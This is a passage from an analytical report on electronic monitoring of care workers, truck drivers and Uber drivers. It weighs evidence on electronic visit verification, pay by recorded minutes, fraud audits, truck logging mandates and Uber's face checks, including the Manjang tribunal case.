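Clients do administrative work as well. One was limited to ten hours of care a day and feared she might lose future services if EVV recorded too much time. She kept a running total of minutes in her head and described the result as chaos. She did this partly because the system sometimes recorded the wrong time, so her records could exceed the limit even if she received no extra care.

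Some clients worry about their safety. A survivor of sexual assault, whose attacker was still stalking her, used to give a post office box as her address. She told Miller and colleagues that EVV required a real address, and she feared he would find her. She did not report that anyone had leaked the address, but she had lost a precaution she relied on. Requiring a real address makes sense for checking visits, but the rule did not allow for her situation.

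Distrust can also change how people behave at home. Data & Society found Ohio clients in anti-EVV Facebook groups who kept the state's device in the garage, the doghouse or a drawer in case its microphone was on. Ohio said that it had disabled the cameras and that the microphone came on only for the recording function, but these clients were not convinced. Members of a group that opposes EVV are not typical clients, and their fears are not evidence that the device recorded anything else.

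### Clients who go out less

Location checks cause trouble when care doesn't happen at home. One client told Gallopyn and Iezzoni about meeting a worker downtown for 20 minutes to empty a leg bag, which collects urine, and get something quick to eat. Clocking in and out for that seemed absurd to the client. Another client suggested that her worker stop at the grocery store on the way to the house, but the worker refused because she had to clock in first.

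In Arkansas, a client named Kevin and his care worker Melissa, who live together, stopped for a meal after a doctor's appointment ran late. According to Eubanks, Melissa's agency phoned the next morning to ask why she had clocked out at Pizza Hut, although Kevin's care plan covered meals and transport. The state later said that its geofence messages were informational and did not indicate an error, but Melissa still had to explain the stop to her employer.

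Relatives who provide paid care can have the same problem. In *Electronic Visit Verification Surveils Homecare Workers and Clients*, Shestack retells the case of Rafaela from Data & Society's research. Rafaela looks after her mother and two young children, and the app flags visits when she sometimes brings her mother to her own house. An Ohio mother who cares for her daughter around the clock told Miller and colleagues that she and her daughter often stay with her brother at a lake an hour away. She expected to have to correct the records from those trips, too.

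Even before EVV, some care plans did not allow workers to help clients outside the home, but clients could work around those limits. Gallopyn and Iezzoni point out that EVV enforces them. The state sees EVV as detecting hours it did not authorise, while clients see it as taking away the informal arrangements that let them have a job or see friends. Changing the software won't settle that disagreement if the care plan still forbids help outside the home.

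Eubanks told Marketplace that a third of respondents to NCIL's survey said they had stayed at home more often since starting to use EVV. They worried that the system would flag a visit as fraud and cause lost wages. Mateescu likewise describes a chilling effect on clients' daily lives, which she attributes to "ambient criminalization", an atmosphere in which workers and clients feel under suspicion even if nobody has accused them.

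The survey shows that some people changed their behaviour, but one third is not a reliable estimate for all clients. NCIL had opposed EVV since before it became law and announced the survey in its own newsletter, whose readers were likely to share its concerns. In its public summary, NCIL gives no sample size and urges members to use the results as talking points with Congress. The survey also appeared in August 2020, when many disabled people were staying at home because of COVID-19. Respondents may have been right about their own reasons, but the pandemic makes it harder to separate the effect of EVV from other reasons they stayed at home.

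### What clients and workers valued

Nine of the 23 people who discussed EVV with Gallopyn and Iezzoni said something good about it. One worker liked clocking in with her phone because she often lost her paper timesheets but never left her phone behind. Another preferred using her own phone to using clients' landlines, which often broke down. A client whose worker tried to avoid some of her duties thought EVV was good for workers because those who didn't stay for their full hours wouldn't get paid.

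Interviewees in the study by Miller and colleagues also said that EVV encouraged workers to arrive on time. Some thought that, when it worked properly, it produced more accurate and secure records than paper. Several of these interviewees still felt that the harms outweighed the benefits. These views are consistent, since a client can want proof that her worker came at nine and still resent having to explain why they left at ten.

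Opinions of EVV in Gallopyn and Iezzoni's sample seem to have depended partly on who ran the care. All four satisfied workers worked for agencies. Three of the five clients who found EVV useful received their care through an agency, although at most four of the 13 clients did. The numbers are far too small to establish a pattern, and Gallopyn and Iezzoni say their sample could not capture differences between types of care. But a difference is plausible, because an agency's client may not know who will come or when, which makes an independent record useful. A client who hires and supervises her own worker already knows when the worker arrived, so EVV gives her little new information and reduces her control.

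One client who had employed a few unreliable workers over the years concluded, sensibly, that EVV should be a choice.

### England: when recorded minutes decide the pay

English councils buy most home care from private companies. Many councils require the companies to monitor visits electronically, usually through calls from the client's landline, as in Illinois. But the payment rule can be much harsher than in Illinois, with councils paying only for the minutes the system records.

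For *Care in a Time of Austerity*, Hayes and Moore (2016) interviewed 14 women who worked in home care in two neighbouring council areas in south-west England. They recruited through social media and local networks so that employers would not know who had taken part. Moore and Hayes (2018), in *The Electronic Monitoring of Care Work*, used the same interviews and added others with council officers, care companies and a supplier of monitoring systems, so the two publications are not independent evidence about workers. Their advantage over the American studies is that the researchers could compare what workers said with what the councils and companies said.

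The workers said the system docked their pay for short visits but often didn't pay them for long ones. For example, if a visit is scheduled from 10:00 to 10:30 and traffic delays the worker until 10:15, she has to stay until 10:45 to provide the full half hour. But her pay stops at 10:30, so she gets 15 minutes' pay for 30 minutes of care. If she leaves at 10:30 instead, she gets the same pay and the client loses half the visit.

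Delays were hard to avoid because some companies scheduled visits back to back or allowed five minutes for journeys that took longer. Most of that travel was also unpaid. The UK Homecare Association, which represents employers, estimates that travel takes up about 19 per cent of home care workers' time.

One worker was on duty from 7am to 2pm, made six visits and was paid for three and a quarter hours, or 46 per cent of the time. Another would spend 15 hours in uniform and be paid for five to eight of them. Some of her unpaid hours were gaps between visits, when she wasn't working in the ordinary sense but could do little else. A third worker said a colleague had calculated a loss of £50 a week since monitoring began. That is nearly seven hours' pay at £7.45 an hour, the lowest rate one local company quoted.

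Emergencies could add to workers' unpaid time. When a stairlift broke down with a client on it and her disabled husband stranded upstairs, the worker stayed for several hours until engineers came, and was not paid for the extra time. Workers also lost pay when they forgot to log in, or when a relative was using the client's phone. In one of the two areas, the council did not pay for visits that workers had failed to log correctly.

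Rounding visit times also created problems. A company manager explained that under the existing system of 15-minute bands, a worker who stayed 22 minutes got 15 minutes' pay, while one who stayed 23 minutes got 30. This gave workers a reason to stay until the cut-off, even when the client had asked only for tea and toast. The council planned to remove this incentive by paying to the minute. But under that system, a worker who finishes the work of a half-hour visit in 20 minutes loses a third of the pay and still has to fill the gap before the next visit.

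The councils' figures support the workers' claim that money had left the system. Both councils had saved by paying for actual instead of scheduled time, and one had cut its purchasing budget for adult social care by 10 per cent. Hampshire County Council, elsewhere in southern England, saved more than £1 million in 2013–14. Not all of these savings came out of wages, since some visits were shorter than the council had paid for, and sometimes a client sent the worker away because a daughter was there. But the company still had to cover travel, training and supervision from a payment based only on time with clients, and it could pass much of that pressure on to its staff.

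In the English interviews, a council officer said that monitoring also helped workers. If a client complained that nobody had come, the worker could prove that she had been there, though not that she had given the client his medicine. The same council's service manager said the system showed that someone had been in the house for half an hour, but she could have spent that time sitting down.

Monitoring does not have to reduce pay. Hayes and Moore cite a 2010 study by Brown and Korczynski of care workers whom a council employed directly, with guaranteed hours and wages. Monitoring made them work harder, but it did not reduce the extra effort they chose to make for clients. By contrast, many of the private companies' workers were on zero-hours contracts, under which an employer doesn't have to offer any work, though monitoring also cut into the pay of those with guaranteed hours. One woman's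 contract guaranteed her 37 paid hours a fortnight but did not limit how many hours she might have to work to accumulate them.

This is a reason to be cautious about applying the English results to the United States, where payment rules vary by state. The risk is greatest where a payer covers only recorded time with the client and the employer passes the shortfall on to workers.

Moore and Hayes also studied seven English councils that had adopted the Ethical Care Charter, a set of standards for pay and conditions drawn up by the public service union UNISON. Only one of them paid companies by the minute. The others generally considered this incompatible with paying workers for travel and a living wage. Where the charter had worked, councils had put in extra money. In the council that paid by the minute, one company still paid its workers for the scheduled time and covered the difference itself.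 It suggested that companies often do this because replacing staff is expensive.

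## Whether the checks achieve their purpose: home care fraud and truck drivers' hours

The lost minutes and late pay would be easier to justify if electronic visit verification (EVV) prevented a lot of fraud. It has helped investigators catch some workers who billed for visits they never made, but there is no good estimate of how much money it saves. There is better evidence on electronic logs of truck drivers' hours, which have been required in most US long-haul trucks since December 2017. Drivers broke the limits on working hours much less often afterwards, but crashes don't seem to have fallen.

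### How much fraud there is

Personal care produces far more fraud convictions than any other named type of Medicaid service. The *Medicaid Fraud Control Units Annual Report* (2026), from the federal health department's Inspector General (HHS OIG), lists 856 fraud convictions in the 2025 financial year. Care workers account for 326 of them, or 38 per cent, and the next-highest type of provider for 63. KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Home Care Amid CMS Focus on Potential Fraud and Abuse* reports 298 convictions of care workers for the year before. The kind of fraud that led to about 200 federal investigations before the EVV mandate has continued since.

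The amount of money involved is harder to determine. The fraud units recovered almost $2 billion in 2025, or $4.64 for every dollar they cost, but $650 million of that came from a single consulting firm that had advised an opioid manufacturer. Some convictions of care workers involve very small sums. The Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Announces 2 Convictions and an Arrest* (2025) describes a court ordering a worker to repay $393.75 for claiming to be caring for a client in one town while she was working for Amazon in another.

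Conviction counts can't show whether EVV works, either, because they should eventually fall if it deters fraud but rise if it helps investigators find it. Convictions of all kinds from these units' cases fell from 1,564 in 2016 to 1,185 in 2025, but the sharp drop came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

The Congressional Budget Office's forecast of $290 million in savings over ten years is an uncertain guide to how much fraud EVV would prevent. Healthcare Dive reports that the office made the forecast in 2016 for an earlier bill, which also cut federal payments to states that failed to introduce EVV. Part of the expected saving may therefore have come from those cuts rather than from preventing fraud.

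### Few cases in Arkansas, billions unverified in New York

Arkansas has used its current EVV system since January 2021. CMS's *Arkansas Focused Program Integrity Review* (2025), which covers the 2020 to 2022 financial years, concludes that the state complied with the EVV law. But Arkansas referred very few suspected frauds to prosecutors, suspended few payments and recovered little money.

The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone was looking for fraud, although there may have been little to find, or EVV may have deterred it. Ten of the state Medicaid inspector's 22 anti-fraud posts were vacant, and only one post was for investigating personal care, a programme that spent $69.5 million on 7,241 people in 2022. Arkansas also had not asked clients whether they had received the personal care that agencies and workers billed for, and CMS told it to start doing so.

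New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, checked whether the required records existed. Finger Lakes Daily News' *Billions in Medicaid Home Care Services in New York Lacked Required Verification* reports that Medicaid paid more than $31 billion for personal care and home health care between January 2021 and March 2023. According to Wachira and Kiriama, $14.5 billion of the payments the comptroller examined lacked the required verification. Newsday's *DiNapoli's audit questions billions of dollars in NY's home health care program* adds that 44 per cent of services had no verification, and that one bill charged $207 for one second of care. In response, the health department promised, among other things, to issue reminders.

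New York paid these claims anyway, so a missing record can't have mattered much to the agencies. New York State (2026) has since told CMS that its health department and its Medicaid inspector both use EVV data to fight fraud. But the $14.5 billion is the value of care for which the state lacked EVV records, not an estimate of fraud, and much of that care may have taken place as billed.

### Fraud, improper payment and missing paperwork

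Fraud is deliberate deception for money, such as an agency billing for a visit that it knows nobody made. An improper payment is one that the state should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, whatever anyone intended. If an agency bills two hours for a one-hour visit by mistake, the payment for the second hour is improper. Missing paperwork is a gap in the evidence, as when a worker bathes a client from nine to ten but forgets to clock in.

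Official totals combine these categories. Under federal guidance, reviewers are supposed to count a payment as an error if they lack the documents to tell whether it was proper. The rule is reasonable for an auditor, since otherwise an agency could escape scrutiny by losing its files. But it means that a total of "improper" payments can include proper ones, so it doesn't measure how much money was stolen.

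The confusion matters a great deal in Colorado. HHS OIG's federal audit *Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System*, published in July 2026, examined a random sample of 160 claim lines from the 1.3 million, worth $299 million, that Colorado paid in the year to June 2024. A claim line can cover one visit or many, and some of the sampled lines had more than one fault.

| What the auditors found | Claim lines out of 160 | What they recommended about the money |
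|---|---|---|
| At least one visit entered by hand | 62 | No refund |
| At least one visit missing from EVV | 17 | No refund |
| No location in the EVV record | 16 | No refund |
| GPS alert that nobody had reviewed | 16 | No refund |
| No proof of a complete background check | 23 | Refund |
| More hours billed than the timesheets supported | 14 | Refund |
| Pay rate too high | 8 | Refund |
| No approved care plan on file | 4 | Refund |
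| Timesheet that did not list tasks | 50 | CMS to decide |

The first four rows are the EVV faults. They affected 91 of the 160 lines, and the auditors estimate that such faults affected 52 per cent of all lines in the state, give or take about eight percentage points. None of the money the auditors want back depends on those faults. They estimate overpayments of at least $15.7 million, about 5 per cent of the total, including a federal share of $8.0 million. This estimate is deliberately cautious, as they used the lower end of the range their sample supported. Even so, the share of claims with a faulty EVV record is a very poor guide to the share of money wrongly paid.

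EVV data did help with one of the other findings. The recorded locations showed that agencies had charged Denver's higher rate for eight lines of care outside Denver, in one case about 50 miles north of the city. These were pricing errors, and nobody has suggested that the workers missed the visits.

The most startling claim billed 3,876 quarter-hour units over eight days, or about 121 hours a day. The timesheets supported about five hours a day. The agency explained that it had waited for the state to renew clients' eligibility, then billed months of earlier care under March dates. That may well be true, but the system should have stopped the claim. Colorado already denies claims that lack the necessary EVV records, but its software checks only the agency, client, type of service and dates, not the hours. If a claim covers several dates, the software doesn't check them all. One line had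 29 dates of service and EVV records for only six of them. A hard edit like this can miss excessive hours, yet still hold up an honest worker's pay because of one missing record.

### Colorado's objections

Colorado disagreed with most of the findings. State officials told The Denver Gazette (2026) that most were "isolated documentation issues, not evidence that services were not delivered". On background checks, the state pointed out that the auditors had not identified any ineligible workers. HHS OIG replied that Colorado's own rules require the checks before a worker starts, so the state can't show that the payments were allowable without proof of the checks. The auditors have the better legal argument, and an unvetted worker is a risk to a client, but a missing background check is not evidence that the client went without care.

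The last row of the table covers a dispute over much more money. In all 50 sampled claims from clients who direct their own care, the timesheets gave dates and times but not tasks. HHS OIG therefore set aside an estimated $45.7 million in federal money for CMS to rule on. Colorado argues that CMS approved its programme without requiring a list of tasks on every timesheet. The auditors did not find that anyone had stolen this money.

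The state's complaint about the sample is weaker. The state noted that three agencies accounted for 13 of the 14 claims with excess hours, and argued that a few unusual agencies had inflated the estimate for everyone. HHS OIG answered that these claims came from a separate part of the sample and did not affect the estimate for the rest.

Colorado also said that only 19 to 25 per cent of visits are entered by hand, against 38 per cent in the sample, which it took as a sign that the sample was untypical. But both figures could easily be right, because the state was counting visits and the auditors were counting claim lines with at least one manual visit. If 22 per cent of visits are manual and a line contains two visits, the chance that at least one is manual is 1 − (1 − 0.22)², or 39 per cent.

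HHS OIG wants Colorado to limit manual entries, and some of its findings look odd. One client had 185 visit records in a year, all manual. The state fears that rigid caps would disrupt care, yet it already has a demanding rule for clients who direct their own care. Colorado HCPF's *Important Update* (2025), a letter from the state's Medicaid department, requires them to achieve an EVV score of at least 80 per cent each month or receive a strike. Colorado blamed a software defect, not workers or clients, for the missing locations and unreviewed GPS alerts. It says it corrected the defect for users of the state's own system in July 2025.

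HHS OIG's *Electronic Visit Verification System for Medicaid In-Home Services* (2022), the page for the series of audits that includes Colorado's, lists four more audits in progress and still shows all six Colorado recommendations as open. A broader HHS OIG study, *Use of Electronic Visit Verification Data for Medicaid Personal Care Services* (2024), could be more useful. It is meant to examine how complete the data are and how states use them against fraud. HHS OIG expected to publish it in the 2026 financial year, which ended in September, but it doesn't appear to have come out.

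### Which frauds a clock-in can catch

EVV works best against a worker who claims to be at a client's home but is somewhere else, because it records the worker's location and a paper timesheet does not. In November 2025, Arkansas arrested a care worker for allegedly billing $11,576 for care she did not provide. According to the state's Attorney General, EVV records show that she was nowhere near her clients' homes at the times she reported.

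A worker who cheats slightly more carefully can get round the check. Staff at one Massachusetts agency told Wachira and Kiriama about "drive-by" clock-ins, in which a worker stops close enough to the house to clock in within the geofence, then leaves without going in. Cheating can be even easier when workers clock in by phone call. In Colorado, they may call from any number on the client's approved list, including mobile numbers, and the state's database then fills in the client's address. HHS OIG pointed out that a worker could therefore call from her own home and be recorded as being at the client's.

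A GPS check can confirm where a worker's login was used, but not who used it. For one Colorado client, GPS records showed one worker at the house on five consecutive days, but a different worker signed the timesheets. The agency said that the first worker had car trouble and the second had filled in. If so, somebody at the house was using the absent worker's login. A face or voice check might have exposed the swap, but it might also have left the client without care that week.

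Collusion between a worker and a client defeats most checks. If they agree to report visits that never happen and split the wages, the client can lend a phone, confirm the visits and sign the timesheets, and both can supply a genuine face or voice whenever the software requires one. Their location data may look perfect, particularly if they live together. An unannounced visit or a tip from somebody who knows them is more likely to catch them. The Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Secures Conviction of Lepanto Woman for Medicaid Fraud* describes a different kind of case, in which an anonymous tip led to the conviction of a worker who had billed for two children she was not looking after. She had to repay $3,150.

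The largest frauds can come from agencies' owners, who control the billing and don't need to visit anyone's home. Wachira and Kiriama cite the 2024 conviction of a co-owner of a Massachusetts home health agency who defrauded Medicaid of at least $100 million over four years, about 8,600 times the amount in the Arkansas arrest. In Minnesota, prosecutors allege that an agency billed more than $3 million for care it didn't provide, misdescribed or had no right to charge for. According to Home Health Line's *Minnesota home care agency charged for $3 million in Medicaid fraud* (2026), investigators relied on witnesses and financial records.

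EVV can still help detect fraud by owners if the state compares the hours they bill with the hours their workers recorded, which Colorado was not doing before it paid. But an owner who can also enter visits by hand can add the missing records.

### Searching the records for signs of fraud

Anomaly scoring rates each visit, worker or agency by how far it departs from a rule or from the usual pattern, so that investigators can start with the most extreme cases. CMS encouraged Ohio to look for such outliers in its EVV data. The 2026 preprint by Wachira and Kiriama illustrates what this kind of search can find and how it can mislead.

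The analysis covered 15,172 visits that 52 workers at one Massachusetts agency made between January and May 2026. It used a spreadsheet and six fixed tests, which looked for GPS alerts, visits without verified status, visits of exactly eight minutes, manual changes to both the start and end times, records entered in batches afterwards, and journeys that seemed impossibly fast.

The strongest result concerns one worker, for whom 1,304 of 1,441 visits were recorded as lasting exactly eight minutes. In whole minutes, that is the shortest visit that ordinary rounding counts as a 15-minute unit. Real visits vary in length, so the pattern certainly warrants investigation, but it doesn't show who created it. The worker may have been cutting visits short, or the office or its software may have been filling in a standard time.

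GPS alerts were much less useful to investigators, because 84 per cent of visits had one. Where the system recorded a distance from the patient's address, the median was 391 metres, which could reflect anything from a poor signal to a worker waiting in a car park. The 1,410 visits more than ten kilometres away deserve more attention, though some may have been legitimate outings. Wachira and Kiriama give these as 9.3 per cent of all visits, but they make up 28 per cent of the 4,983 records that included a distance.

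For the travel test, the researchers divided the distance between consecutive visits by the time between them and got speeds of 87 to 230 miles per hour. These speeds prove only that at least one recorded time or place was wrong, although the researchers call them mathematical proof that somebody fabricated locations. A nurse might, for example, leave a patient at 9:40 and forget to clock out. If her office enters the scheduled finish of 10:00 and she clocks in 12 miles away at 10:05, she appears to have driven at 144 miles per hour, though she had 25 minutes for the journey.

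They also put the agency's potential financial exposure for the period at $246,610. This is the total value of visits without verified status, so it also measures missing paperwork rather than fraud losses.

Perhaps Wachira and Kiriama's most important finding, which came from two software companies, is that agencies can change flagged visits to verified ones before sending their records to the state. A second agency, which routinely cleared GPS alerts this way, reported 96 per cent compliance. Many of those corrections may have been honest, but a state that sees only the final status can't distinguish an agency with accurate records from one that is good at clearing alerts. Wachira and Kiriama sensibly propose that agencies report GPS-verified and manually verified visits separately.

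They are less persuasive when they treat other agencies' refusal to take part as a sign of guilt. They telephoned 20 more agencies on 15 and 16 June and submitted the paper on the 16th. An agency with nothing to hide could easily have needed more than two days to approve the release of patient data.

### Truck drivers' hours

The United States limits how long truck drivers can work before resting, because tired drivers are dangerous. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Electronic logging devices record driving automatically, using data from the engine. In 2015 the Department of Transportation predicted that requiring these devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

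*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested whether this happened. The study used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to the start of September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. It compared smaller companies, which had mostly waited to install the devices until the law forced them to, with eight large trucking companies. The large companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them.

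The mandate's estimated effect is the change at small companies minus the change at large ones, the same method that could isolate EVV's effect on worker turnover. The estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is a fairly big assumption when one group consists of eight large companies and the other includes people who own a single truck.

The devices clearly improved compliance with the hours rules. Companies with one truck had 43 per cent fewer hours violations after the mandate. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36 per cent at first and by more than half once the government strictly enforced the mandate. These figures may understate the improvement, because inspectors could miss violations that drivers had hidden in paper logs.

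But the same single-truck companies had 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, and crashes at small companies did not fall and may even have risen. The researchers suggest that drivers responded to strict limits on their hours by trying to cover more miles in the time they had. For example, a driver who used to exceed the 11-hour driving limit by an hour could cover 720 miles at 60 miles per hour. To cover the same distance in 11 hours, she has to average more than 65 miles per hour, and if she is paid by the mile, she loses money by covering less.

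The finding on crashes is less certain than the one on hours, because crashes are much rarer than violations and the study followed companies for less than nine months after the mandate began, with only five months of strict enforcement. The data can't rule out a modest safety benefit that took longer to appear. Still, the Department of Transportation had promised fewer crashes, and FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government could not confirm the mandate had improved safety.

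### What carries over to home care

The trucking study is a good reason not to treat compliance as success. If Colorado limits manual entries, the share of visits with an automatic record will probably rise, but that increase won't show whether more clients received their care or the state lost less money.

The side effect in trucking depends on how drivers are paid, so it may not carry over to home care. A care worker on an hourly wage gains nothing by working faster, though one paid a fixed sum per visit might. In home care, dishonest people seem more likely to switch methods, for instance from inventing timesheets to clocking in from the street. This is a guess based on the system's weaknesses, and nobody seems to have measured it.

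Honest mistakes are probably also more common in home care, because most EVV records depend on the worker clocking in and out, while a truck's driving record comes automatically from its engine. A missing visit record is therefore weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a gap in a truck's driving log.

A mandate can also lead to more monitoring than the law requires. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that once trucking companies had to buy logging devices, they could build wider surveillance of their drivers on top of them. The same could happen in home care, where the mandate has already put GPS apps on many workers' phones.

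The biggest difference is that researchers could judge the trucking mandate by crashes, which the government counts separately from drivers' logs. Home care has no similar count of visits that never happened. States could create one by asking a random sample of clients each month what care they had received, although this would miss fraud that clients took part in, and clients with dementia would need another approach. It is too late to collect a baseline from before EVV, but hard edits and limits on manual entries are still spreading. A state could start the survey before it introduces them and compare the results with those from a state that has no such plans, to find out whether the stricter rules stop fraud or only improve the records.

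## Face checks on Uber drivers and food couriers in the United Kingdom

Uber began face checks on its UK drivers in April 2020. Five months earlier, London's transport authority had refused to renew Uber's licence, partly because impostors had been driving on other people's accounts. Uber's audits had traced 14,788 trips to 24 people, so it had a count of the fraud it wanted to stop, unlike the US states that introduced electronic visit verification (EVV). There is no comparable public count of the genuine drivers and couriers whom the checks have locked out. The evidence about them comes from licence appeals, union casework and one long tribunal case.

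### The fraud behind the check

A minicab driver in London needs a private hire licence from Transport for London (TfL), and a company that takes the bookings, such as Uber, needs an operator's licence. TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) explains why TfL refused Uber an operator's licence. A change to Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts, so a passenger who compared the driver with the picture in the app would have seen a match. Their trips were all uninsured, and TfL had already revoked the licence of one of these drivers.

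Uber appealed and could keep operating in the meantime. *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020), the Westminster Magistrates' Court judgment, describes how slowly the company understood the problem. In the first case, in November 2018, a man's photograph appeared on a woman's account. Uber dismissed the driver and thought a software fix had solved the problem, but more cases turned up. An audit that one of its managers called "a disaster" missed 13 drivers. The judge found that Uber had mishandled the fraud but had not covered it up. In September 2020 he granted an 18-month licence because the company had improved, noting that the test of fitness "does not require perfection".

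Uber had about 45,000 drivers in London, so the audits found roughly one impostor for every 1,900 drivers, though each impostor averaged more than 600 trips. Computer Weekly's *TfL under fire for relying on Uber facial-verification data in licensing decisions* (2021) quotes a letter to the mayor in which the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and two campaign groups cited an even lower rate of 21 drivers who had shared access out of 90,000 analysed. They argued that face checks were disproportionate because Uber had since fixed the flaw in its app.

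A face check would not necessarily have caught these impostors. It compares a new selfie with the account's profile picture, which the impostors had replaced with their own. The check therefore relies on Uber to keep the profile picture genuine. Uber compares that picture with the driver's licence, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber introduces ’selfie’ facial recognition check at random times for UK drivers* (2020). The check works better against a simpler fraud, in which a driver lends a friend the login without changing the picture.

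### Whether the regulator required it

TfL denies that it required face recognition. A spokeswoman told TechCrunch in March 2021 that Uber's licence required only adequate safety systems, according to the App Drivers & Couriers Union's copy of the article, *Uber under pressure over facial recognition checks for drivers*. The relevant condition, which names no technology, requires Uber to maintain "appropriate systems, processes and procedures" to confirm that TfL has licensed the driver and that Uber has permitted that person to use the app.

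The union says TfL nevertheless pressed Uber hard to adopt the technology. Some evidence supports this. Days before the refusal, City AM's *Uber ‘under pressure to collect driver biometrics’ to secure London licence* reported, relying on sources who had spoken to Wired, that Uber might have to provide scans of drivers' faces or fingerprints. TfL's director of licensing, Helen Chapman, also told the court that TfL had taken "an active interest" in Uber's plans. She called the check "a step in the right direction", but said it was too new for her to judge how well it worked.

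Both accounts can be true. TfL specified a result, and Uber, with its licence at stake, chose a method it had good reason to think TfL would like. The US law on EVV also leaves the method open, since it requires a record of location but not GPS. Who chose the method matters for deciding whom to blame but makes little difference to a driver. On the day it won its appeal, Uber (2020) announced that every UK driver had to take a selfie before starting to use the app.

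### How the check works

Uber's Real-Time ID Check requires drivers to take selfies at random times when they log on. Drivers choose whether software (Microsoft's Face API) or human reviewers will compare the selfie with their profile picture. Both options require the selfie, so drivers can avoid the software but not the face check. Uber said at the launch that it would delete any biometric data within 24 hours and immediately suspend any driver who failed the check, pending an investigation.

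The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) summarises how Uber, in its defence to a discrimination claim, described the later stages of the check for couriers. If the software finds no match, three reviewers look at the pictures. The courier fails if at least two decide that the faces differ or that the selfie is a photograph of a photograph. The same majority rule applies when a courier chooses human checking from the start.

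Couriers may send a substitute if they register that person, so after a first failed face check, Uber asked whether the courier had been using a substitute. A second failure, at any later time, led to deactivation unless the courier won an appeal, so one wrong result could count against a courier for years.

If the worker is a licensed driver, Uber also reports the matter to TfL. Uber told TechCrunch that it must do this when a driver fails an identity check, while Computer Weekly describes a duty to report dismissals.

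### How a failed match can cost a public licence

TfL normally writes to a driver about such a report and considers the reply, but if it suspects identity fraud, it may revoke the licence immediately. The driver can appeal to a magistrates' court but cannot drive for Uber or any rival until the court decides. Uber, by contrast, could carry on trading during its own appeal.

One driver failed a face check while delivering food for Uber Eats. Uber closed both his courier and driver accounts, and TfL revoked his private hire licence, although no passenger was involved. On 5 July 2021 the City of London Magistrates' Court ordered TfL to restore the licence and pay his legal costs. According to his solicitor's notes, the court found that TfL had relied on Uber's evidence without investigating for itself, and called its decision "perverse and unreasonable". Because the notes come from the winning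 side, the exact words may not be reliable. TfL told Computer Weekly that it acts immediately on reports of driver identity fraud to protect passengers.

That policy is reasonable for a proven impostor, but a failed match is only a reason to investigate. TfL could have asked Uber for both photographs and invited the driver to bring his passport to TfL's office. A suspension of a few days would have protected passengers while TfL investigated.

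Another driver, Imran Raja, lost his account and licence after a check. When the union intervened, Uber accepted that its review had failed him, apologised and restored his account. He also got his licence back. The same court restored the licence of Abdifatah Abdalla, whose case did not involve a face check. Uber had accused him of sharing his account because of two sign-in attempts from different places.

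The union and its allies have published several figures. James Farrar, the union's general secretary, told Carey (2021), in *Uber faces legal action over facial recognition ID checks in UK*, that the union had won every licence appeal it had taken to the magistrates. Worker Info Exchange, the data rights group he founded, has also made claims.

| Claim | Reply from Uber |
|---|---|
| Seven drivers lost work, and faced action against their licences, after failed face or other identity checks (union, March 2021) | One broke the rules by showing a photograph instead of taking a selfie. Staff twice failed to recognise another, who had grown a beard. Uber gave no details of the other five. |
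| TfL revoked three licences solely because of face checks (Worker Info Exchange, March 2021) | Uber would not say how many such deactivations it had reported to TfL. |
| The checks discriminate against people of colour (union, October 2021) | Drivers can choose human checking, at least two people review a case before Uber removes anyone, and drivers can appeal. |

Seven cases are weak evidence of how often the check fails, because the union hears mainly from people who have failed it. Uber knows how many have passed and how many have failed, but the union doesn't know how many have passed. Uber's explanation of the bearded driver still matters, because Uber blames the human reviewers, who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Farrar's winning record is also better evidence of poor investigation by TfL than of poor software, because the union may take only its strongest cases to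 court, and some of them, like Abdalla's, depended on location.

### Pa Edrissa Manjang's case

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black man of African descent, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. According to the BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the app did not regularly ask for selfies then, but later asked for them more often.

At 9.13pm on 30 April 2021, Uber emailed him that it had permanently suspended him for repeatedly sharing his account. Shortly before midnight, he received another message saying that he had failed a face check. He replied that he had not shared the account, that the algorithm appeared to be racist, and that this was probably why he had to submit photographs several times a day. Uber restated its decision. The next morning it cited "continued mismatches", and he asked for a human to look at his photographs. An agent called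 Ken assured him that Uber would never discriminate, but said that the account would stay closed and that he would not get a phone call.

Uber gave the tribunal a different explanation that November. Its records showed 43 checks between September 2020 and late April 2021. Manjang chose the software for 36 of them and passed every time. He chose human reviewers for the other seven and failed once, on 1 December 2020. When he did not register a substitute, Uber recorded a first failure. On 28 and 29 April, its systems flagged four login attempts whose times and places suggested that more than one person might be using the account.

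*Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2023), a later decision in the case, sets out the rule Uber says it applied, under which four suspicious log-ins plus one past failed face check led to deactivation. The app had also asked Manjang for five selfies between 27 and 29 April. Uber said some of its checks come at intervals and others follow a change of phone combined with unusual log-ins.

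By Uber's own account, Manjang had not failed a face check in April, and the messages saying he had were wrong. The December failure was probably wrong too, because when Uber recovered that selfie, it decided that the picture was dark but likely showed him.

Uber told Silicon UK that automated face verification "was not the reason" the former driver lost access (*Ex-Driver Sues Uber Eats Over 'Racist' Facial Recognition System*). Uber's records support this, but the statement omits that a face check contributed. Under the rule as Uber described it, the log-ins would not have been enough to close his account without the failed check from five months earlier. This is consistent with what Worker Info Exchange told TechCrunch in March 2021, that face checks were contributing to deactivations that Uber attributed to location alone.

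Manjang dealt with several people at Uber, but none gave him a proper human review. The first support team passed his complaint to a second, which never sent it to the appeals team. The support staff could not see the face-check records, so they could not tell whether the mismatches they wrote to him about had happened. Uber attributed this to human error and could not establish what review, if any, took place at the time.

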